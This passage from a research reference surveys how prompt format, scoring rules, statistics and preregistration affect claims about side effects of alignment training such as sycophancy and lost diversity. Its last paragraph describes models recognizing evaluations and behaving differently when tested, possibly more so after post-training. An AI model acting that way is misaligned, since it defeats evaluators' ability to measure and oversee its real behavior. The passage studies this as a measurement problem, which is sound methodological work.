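In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method for measuring the range of scores across equivalent prompt formats. They found that formatting changes that preserved the meaning could shift accuracy by up to 76 points, a figure that *Are You Sure You're Sure?* and many other papers cite. Because this is a maximum, it doesn't show how large the shift usually is. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues found in a large study that accuracy differed considerably between paraphrases, and they called for evaluators to use many prompts instead of one. Most papers still report results from a single prompt, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

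Later work traced part of this sensitivity to rigid scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompt for each benchmark. When they scored the open models by the likelihood each assigned to the answer options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared Gemma-2's written answers with the answer key instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

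The ranking of the models also became more stable. Across pairs of prompts, the average rank correlation for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the order never changes. On a mathematics benchmark, the correlation was already 0.96 when answers were scored by a program that recognized equivalent expressions, so a good scoring rule doesn't have to involve a language model.

Some sensitivity remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people grade Gemma's answers to 50 of these questions, and all 12 prompts led to the same verdict on only 52 percent of them. More importantly for claims about side effects, all seven models had been through post-training. Better scoring can recognize a right answer in unexpected words, but it can't help if a base model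 never wrote the right answer.

Using a language model as the judge adds another prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators have to measure how sensitive the judge is to that prompt's wording. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge preferred the same response under two equivalent prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and another judge did so on 7 of 10. The problem is probably milder when the judge has an answer key. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge from two judges.

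### Safety tests with and without answer options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether answer format also affects scores on safety benchmarks. Five tuned models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. The scores are the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
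|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting the user's opinion | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Avoiding social bias (BBQ) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Open-ended questions made the models look safer but less knowledgeable than multiple-choice questions did. A study that measured safety with open-ended questions and ability with multiple choice would therefore get better results on both than a study that did the opposite. However, a program read the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the table can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the grading.

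The format also affected the models unequally. On the sycophancy questions, Opus scored 15 points below GPT-5.2 in multiple choice (42.1 against 57.1 percent) and 15 points above it in open-ended form (75.0 against 60.0). With only 70 questions, each gap has a standard error of roughly 8 points, so the evidence that the gap changed is stronger than the evidence for either model's lead.

Averaging over models can hide an interaction, just as averaging over prompts can. In the main study, with about 60,000 responses, Gringras also tested scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to answer one question. The map-reduce scaffold has the model split a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results. On average it raised resistance to the user's opinion by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

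Gringras then ran two specification curves. Averaged over all the safety tests, map-reduce lowered scores in all 18 specifications of the smaller curve and in 249 of the 256 relevant ones in the larger. Results were much less stable for a scaffold in which a second call to the model criticizes the first answer. The main analysis found a loss of 0.8 points, yet 74.2 percent of the specifications in the larger, exploratory curve showed a significant improvement. The loss was small enough to pass an equivalence test with a 2-point bound, and the sign of such a small effect shouldn't be given much weight.

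### When noise changes the sign

If a true effect is small compared with its standard error, chance alone will often give it the wrong sign. For a normally distributed error, the probability is

$$q = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{\text{SE}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent studies of the same effect then report opposite signs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The table assumes accuracies of about 60 percent and independent errors.

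| True effect | Questions | Wrong sign in one study | Two studies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | 44% | 49% |
| 1 point | 2,000 | 26% | 38% |
| 4 points | 100 | 28% | 40% |
| 4 points | 2,000 | 0.5% | 1% |

When an effect is only 1 point, two studies with 100 questions each will disagree on its direction about half the time from sampling error alone, so a difference in their prompts isn't needed to explain the disagreement.

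The number of responses can make a study look more precise than it is. If a researcher asks 100 questions in ten wordings each, the 1,000 responses aren't independent, because a question that is hard in one wording is usually hard in the others. With *m* responses per question and a correlation of *r* between them, *n* responses carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

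independent ones. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the 1,000 responses to about 156. In Gringras's test of facts about AI, there were 100 responses per format but only 10 different questions. Treating the responses as independent would give a 95 percent interval of about −13 to +11 points for the format effect. Gringras instead resampled whole questions, which gave −16 to +15.

An interval that correctly accounts for variation between questions can still leave out the effect of prompt wording. Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using a different half of the prompt variations on each side, so any declared winner was a mistake. Averaging over the settings with and without worked examples produced a false winner in 18.7 percent of comparisons. Requiring a clear result with the same sign in both settings lowered this to 3.6 percent.

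Random decoding adds more noise. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) drew 50 responses per question and found that scores based on a single random response were unstable, especially on small benchmarks. Always taking the most probable response removes this noise but can hide the behavior under study. As *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out, a model that gives in to the user 20 percent of the time may have a measured rate of 0, because its most probable response is to keep its answer. Repeated sampling does not measure variation between training runs, which researchers can estimate only by training again with different random seeds.

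For a general claim about alignment training, the number of models often matters more than the number of questions. If six base models changed by −6, −3, −1, +1, +4 and +8 points after tuning, the average would be +0.5 with a standard error of about 2. Asking each model another 10,000 questions would barely reduce that error, because it comes mostly from real differences between the models. If each model were equally likely to go up or down, at least four of the six would change in the same direction 69 percent of the time, but all six would do so only 3 percent of the time. The rise in calibration error that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in all six of their models is therefore more informative than a four-to-two split. Models from the same family aren't fully independent, though, so the 3 percent is somewhat too low.

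### How often conclusions reverse

Published reversals can't show how common reversals are, because researchers are more likely to write up a result that overturns an earlier one than a result that confirms it. Suppose they recheck 200 findings and 10 are reversed. If they publish 8 of the 10 reversals but only 10 of the 190 confirmations, reversals make up 44 percent of the published rechecks but 5 percent of all 200. The original findings may also be unrepresentative, since a surprising harm from alignment training attracts more attention than a finding of no change.

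No one seems to have published an estimate of how often findings about the side effects of alignment training reverse under a different evaluation design. The closest figures come from comparisons between models. Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of tuned models across four benchmarks, with and without worked examples. The same model was clearly ahead in both settings in 221 pairs, the lead clearly reversed in 16, and the other 33 were too close to call in at least one setting.

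The conclusion reversed in 16 of the 270 pairs, or 6 percent, but this rate depends heavily on one model. Llama-3.2-3B, which did badly with the layout of the examples, was in 15 of the 16 reversals. The rate was 34 percent for the 44 pairs that included it and 0.4 percent for the rest. Comparisons between base and tuned models may be more like the pairs with Llama, because they often include a model that handles the format badly, but no one has measured this.

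*Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) found that 16 to 32 percent of pairwise rankings of methods reversed, depending on which part of the protocol changed. These figures come from gene network methods and data, so they are a poor guide to reversal rates for language models.

A useful estimate of how often design choices reverse findings about alignment training would need a list of published findings chosen regardless of how fragile they look. Researchers would retest each finding under designs fixed in advance and publish every result. They would also have to count artifacts of the original design separately from cases where the new design measures a different construct, because those cases don't overturn the original finding.

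## Protocol standards for claims about side effects

Retesting the literature would take years, but researchers can make a new claim much harder to overturn by following nine rules. Most take little effort, and each guards against a mistake or misunderstanding that has already occurred.

### Deciding what to compare

A protocol should first state the question and who will use the answer, because without an intended user there is no good reason to prefer one metric to another. Someone who wants ten story ideas and someone who wants a model to reflect a population's opinions both care about diversity, but the results of Shypula and colleagues (2025) and Murthy and colleagues (2024) suggest that tuning can help one but not the other.

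Next, the researcher names the baseline and lists every training stage between it and the tuned model. For a claim about RLHF, the baseline must be the checkpoint from just before RLHF. In 2022, Conjecture wrongly blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's narrow answers. If it had tried to list that model's training stages, it would have found a gap and had reason to doubt the claim.

The researcher then tests each model in the format that suits it, because a chat template can stop a base model from answering properly. When Gupta and colleagues scored written answers in October 2026, four of their base models got only 3 to 19 percent of ordinary questions right in chat format. A second test, using the same format for both models, helps separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. If the two comparisons give different results, the researcher should report both.

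### Checking that both models took the test

For each model and condition, a study should report the share of responses that contain an answer the scorer can read. Yao and colleagues checked this in 2026 and found that, in nearly all their conditions, the letter a model wrote matched the one it assigned the highest probability at least 98.5 percent of the time. However, the Mistral base model wrote no letter on up to a tenth of prompts.

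Unreadable answers can also create a false effect in tuned models. In the 2026 SycEval audit, *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Qwen3-4B hit the length limit in 21 percent of its replies with the format instruction in one position and 38 percent with it in the other. Replies cut off before giving an answer counted as resisting the user, so moving the instruction could have seemed to change sycophancy when it had only changed reply length. The auditors could rule this out only because they had counted the cut-off replies. Adjusting for them barely changed the estimated difference between models, from −6.1 to −6.3 points.

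When many answers are unreadable, a worst-case calculation shows how much they could change the result. In the invented example that opened this reference, 30 of the base model's 100 responses contained no answer and 41 of the others were right. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 41 to 71 percent, depending on how many of the 30 would have been right. The tuned model's 66 percent falls inside that range, so the 25-point bonus could disappear or even reverse. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, applied such bounds to their main results for fixed-format answers, and the effects kept their direction.

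Both models should also answer the same questions, and a test of abandoned answers should use questions that both get right without pressure. Gupta and colleagues had 173 such questions for Llama in plain text. Only the base model abandoned its answer on 36 of them, only the tuned model did on 7, and the two models behaved the same way on the other 130. Treating the two sets of results as independent would give the 17-point difference a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing the models question by question lowers it to 3.6, roughly the same improvement as doubling the number of questions. However, questions that both models get right are easier than average, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

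### Choosing metrics that can disagree

If a metric combines several quantities, a study should report each one separately. De Marez and colleagues showed in 2026 that a flip rate mixes how firmly a model holds its answer with how strongly it is pushed. Effective diversity mixes quality with variety. When the parts move in opposite directions, the combined metric can hide both changes. De Marez and colleagues point to two benchmarks that already separate such parts. PARROT records how far a false expert claim shifts a model's confidence as well as whether the answer changes, and MASK separately tests whether a model's beliefs are accurate and whether its statements match those beliefs.

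The researcher should also use at least two metrics that could plausibly disagree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the principle from psychology that different measures of the same property should agree with one another more than they agree with measures of other properties. Two similar metrics can only show the first kind of agreement. For example, two scores for varied wording would have missed the loss of varied meaning that Karouzos and colleagues found in 2026.

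Huang and Zhang tested how eleven leading commercial models respond when a user objects to their judgment of whether an action was wrong. The user either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the judgment without giving one. The researchers measured how often each model changed its verdict, minus how often it did so in an identical conversation without the objection. Three versions of the stated opinion ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.82, and so did three versions of the dispute (0.88). But the correlation between opinions and disputes was −0.01. A stated opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points, and a mild dispute raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. A researcher who tested only the three stated opinions would have found consistent rankings that did not predict how the models ranked when the user disputed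 their judgment.

### Fixing the rules in advance

All these decisions belong in a plan that the researcher files before the main run. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes how this preregistration can work for AI. Evaluators submit their goals, methods and planned analysis to a repository that records the date, and later add a final report that explains any departures from the plan. They can still change the plan or explore the data, but readers can tell which results came from planned analyses. Most countries require such plans for drug trials. Carro and colleagues note that drug developers had often hidden evidence of side effects, and that AI developers have a similar incentive to report only the benchmarks on which their models do well.

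For a claim about side effects, the plan must specify the scoring rule, how unreadable answers are treated, and the smallest difference that would matter. Yuan (2026) specified in advance the scoring rule, the smallest difference that would matter, and what to conclude if any of the three tasks failed its equivalence test. The paper reports three hypotheses that the results contradicted, which a researcher without a plan on file could easily have left out.

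Still, a registration date proves less in model evaluation than in medicine. A drug trial takes months or years, whereas an evaluator can test an open model overnight, choose the most flattering design and then register it. Carro and colleagues expect evaluators to do this less if outside reviewers ask for changes to the plan. A stronger safeguard is to register before the evaluator has access to the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly defines preregistration as having reviewers approve the experiments, and even drafts of the results reports, before work on the model begins. If the model is already public, someone else could hold back the test questions until the plan is registered.

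Evaluators also need to choose their prompts on separate questions from the ones used for the final score. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 percent of the questions to choose prompts and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. On a test the size of Yuan's, with 160 questions per task, that would leave only 32 to 48 questions for the final score, and each answer would count for 2 or 3 points. A small test would need new questions for choosing prompts, rather than a split of the existing ones. Evaluators should put as much effort into choosing prompts for the base model as for the tuned one, since Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 how much a better prompt could raise the base model's score.

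After the run, the researcher releases every prompt, response and score, because readers can't apply a different scoring rule if they have only the averages. Readers can calculate rates from the counts that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, but they need the responses themselves to check for malformed ones.

### The protocol applied to one claim

Suppose a developer wants to test the claim that "RLHF makes this model less diverse". The claim affects writers who ask the model for story premises, so the developer samples ten responses to each of 200 such requests. Because the claim is about RLHF, the baseline is the SFT checkpoint. The developer also tests the base model, prompted in plain text with two worked examples. One metric counts premises that differ in meaning, and another counts only those that are also good enough to use. A language model judges quality against fixed criteria,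 and human readers check a sample of its decisions. The averages below, for each set of ten responses, are invented.

| Model and format | Readable | Different | Usable | Different and usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 9.2 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| SFT, plain text | 9.4 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| SFT, chat template | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| RLHF, plain text | 9.6 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| RLHF, chat template | 9.9 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

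The developer could report the result like this:

> RLHF made this model's story premises more repetitive, but writers still get about as many different usable ones. We compared the released model with the SFT checkpoint, since only RLHF separates them. Both models answered the same 200 requests ten times each at temperature 1. In the chat template, the average number of different premises fell from 7.4 to 4.6 (90 percent interval for the change: −3.1 to −2.5). The average number of different usable premises went from 4.1 to 4.3 (−0.1 to +0.5), a change within the one-premise limit we had set in advance. This number didn't fall because the number of usable premises, counting repeats, rose from 5.2 to 9.1. In plain text, different premises fell by 1.9 and different usable ones rose by 0.4. At least 94 percent of responses were readable in every condition. We trained the model once and tested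 only story premises, so these results don't show whether it expresses a narrower range of opinions. The plan, prompts, responses and scores are public.

If the base model were the baseline, the same data would show a gain of 1.9 different usable premises in plain text. A careless evaluator could credit the whole gain to RLHF, although SFT accounts for 1.5 of it.

### What existing standards cover

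Evaluators can use open software, such as EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness or the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, to send questions to models and record the results consistently. But they still have design choices to make, because Li and colleagues found in 2026 that different packages can give the same model very different scores.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, went further and standardized the evaluation design for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They had found that published scores for the same model could lead to different conclusions. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, a popular leaderboard put two of Meta's base models, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, within a point of each other (59.4 and 60.2 percent), whereas Meta's own figures put them 11 points apart (67.6 and 78.6). The leaderboard scored the text of each option separately, while Meta listed the options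 with letters. OLMES specifies the questions, the prompt, five worked examples and the scoring rule, and it allows for small models that can't handle lettered options. But it is designed for base models. It has no rule for chat templates and doesn't cover sycophancy or diversity.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analyzed results from 22 leading models in its report AI 800-3. It used generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can separate the sources of variation in scores and estimate how hard each question is. In many cases this gives a more precise estimate of uncertainty than current methods do, which helps in measuring small side effects, but it can't reveal that a base model failed to take the test. The flip counts of July 2026 were an artifact, and a precise interval around them would not have shown that.

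In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked whether benchmarks measure what their developers say they do. In a review of 445 benchmarks, 29 experts found that only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 61 percent defined the property they measured as having several parts, and 81 percent scored at least some answers by exact matching, the kind of rule that produced the false collapse in Yuan's pilot. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend several of the rules given here, including that developers define the property, measure its parts separately, test the ability to follow the answer format on its own, and study the errors. Their recommendations are for people who build benchmarks, so they don't include naming a baseline or registering a comparison in advance.

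Reporting templates can show readers what is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built one and applied it to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the limit on response length. No record linked to a preregistered plan, though some evaluators may have had one. In 181 cases, more than one organization had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. A reporting template also doesn't require a good design, so a study that tested a base model only in a chat template could still fill in every field.

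Official guidance is recent and voluntary. In January 2026, NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, with practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff who evaluate models, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network, which ten governments including the EU formed as a network of AI safety institutes, built on that draft. Its guidance requires the same scoring criteria for every model but lets prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also tells evaluators to keep full logs, read transcripts for formatting errors and refusals, and report uncertainty. These practices would help with claims about an alignment tax, but the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results or test how models tend to behave, so it excludes sycophancy and probably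 diversity.

These standards mostly help people assess or compare finished models. Attributing a change to training is a different task, which is probably why OLMES, the construct-validity checklist, the reporting template and the International Network's guidance don't require evaluators to list the training stages between two models. They also don't require evaluators to test a base model and its tuned version in both kinds of format. *PREP-Eval* would make evaluators justify such choices in advance, but it leaves the choices to them.

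### Objections and practical limits

A single standard can make an arbitrary choice permanent. If everyone used the same prompt, their findings would agree, but they could all be wrong in the same way. NIST seems somewhat sympathetic to this concern, since its draft framework, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organizations build their own tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones. The protocol here avoids most of the problem because it specifies which comparisons to make and disclose, not the wording of the prompts, and because a second format and a second metric can expose a bad choice. Researchers still have to choose a common format, though, and plain text comes in many versions, as Askell and colleagues found in 2021. Some choices matter less than others. For example, the OLMES rules for adjusting scores to the length or probability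 of an option usually came within a point of the best rule available.

The cost of running more tests is a weaker objection to these standards than it first appears. The hypothetical diversity test needs 10,000 responses, which can be used for both metrics and the count of readable answers. Testing ten wordings at four temperatures would raise the total to 400,000, which is more than most claims need. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 tests, or roughly 69,000 per model, but the SycEval auditors left out the leading commercial models for budget reasons. The International Network says that which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize is still an open question. For claims about training, testing both models in both formats should come first, because that comparison has exposed some of the clearest reversals. Gu and colleagues made a similar judgment when they limited the larger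 benchmarks to 1,000 questions, reasoning that prompt format and other choices usually affect scores more than the extra questions would.

Access to checkpoints is a much harder problem. Developers of leading models rarely release the base model or the versions between training stages. Huang and Zhang could compare eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with one another, but not with their own earlier checkpoints. Outsiders can therefore measure how sycophantic such a model is, but not how much of its sycophancy was caused by post-training. Results from open models are a poor substitute because the effects of tuning vary so much between model families.

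Developers could run the central comparison themselves, but their current reporting doesn't inspire confidence. Where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for the same model and benchmark, Reuel and colleagues found that developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outside evaluators supplied 17 percent of them. Giving an independent evaluator private access to the checkpoints would be better. Carro and colleagues already allow for plans that evaluators share only with a trusted third party or review board. Until then, an outsider can report how a model differs from its previous release, without attributing the difference to alignment training.

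Most documented reversals also come from models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters that gave short answers. Huang and Zhang found that wording can change the ranking of much stronger models, so sensitivity to design probably isn't limited to small ones. But they compared finished models, nine of which ran without visible reasoning, so their results don't show that the effect of post-training would reverse. In their arithmetic tests, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. Evaluators of reasoning models therefore need to read the working as well as the final answer.

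The protocol would need more changes for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The International Network leaves agents out of its guidance. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers urged NIST to consider their work on how reliably agents perform. A base model usually can't operate as an agent, so the earliest usable baseline may be an SFT checkpoint. Any comparison would also have to give both models the same tools and number of attempts.

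None of the nine rules solves the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. The International Network warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and asks evaluators to report when a model mentions being tested. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. If post-training makes a model better at recognizing tests, the tuned model may change its behavior for the test while the base model does not, and the measured difference will be wrong even if both models answer the same questions in the same format.
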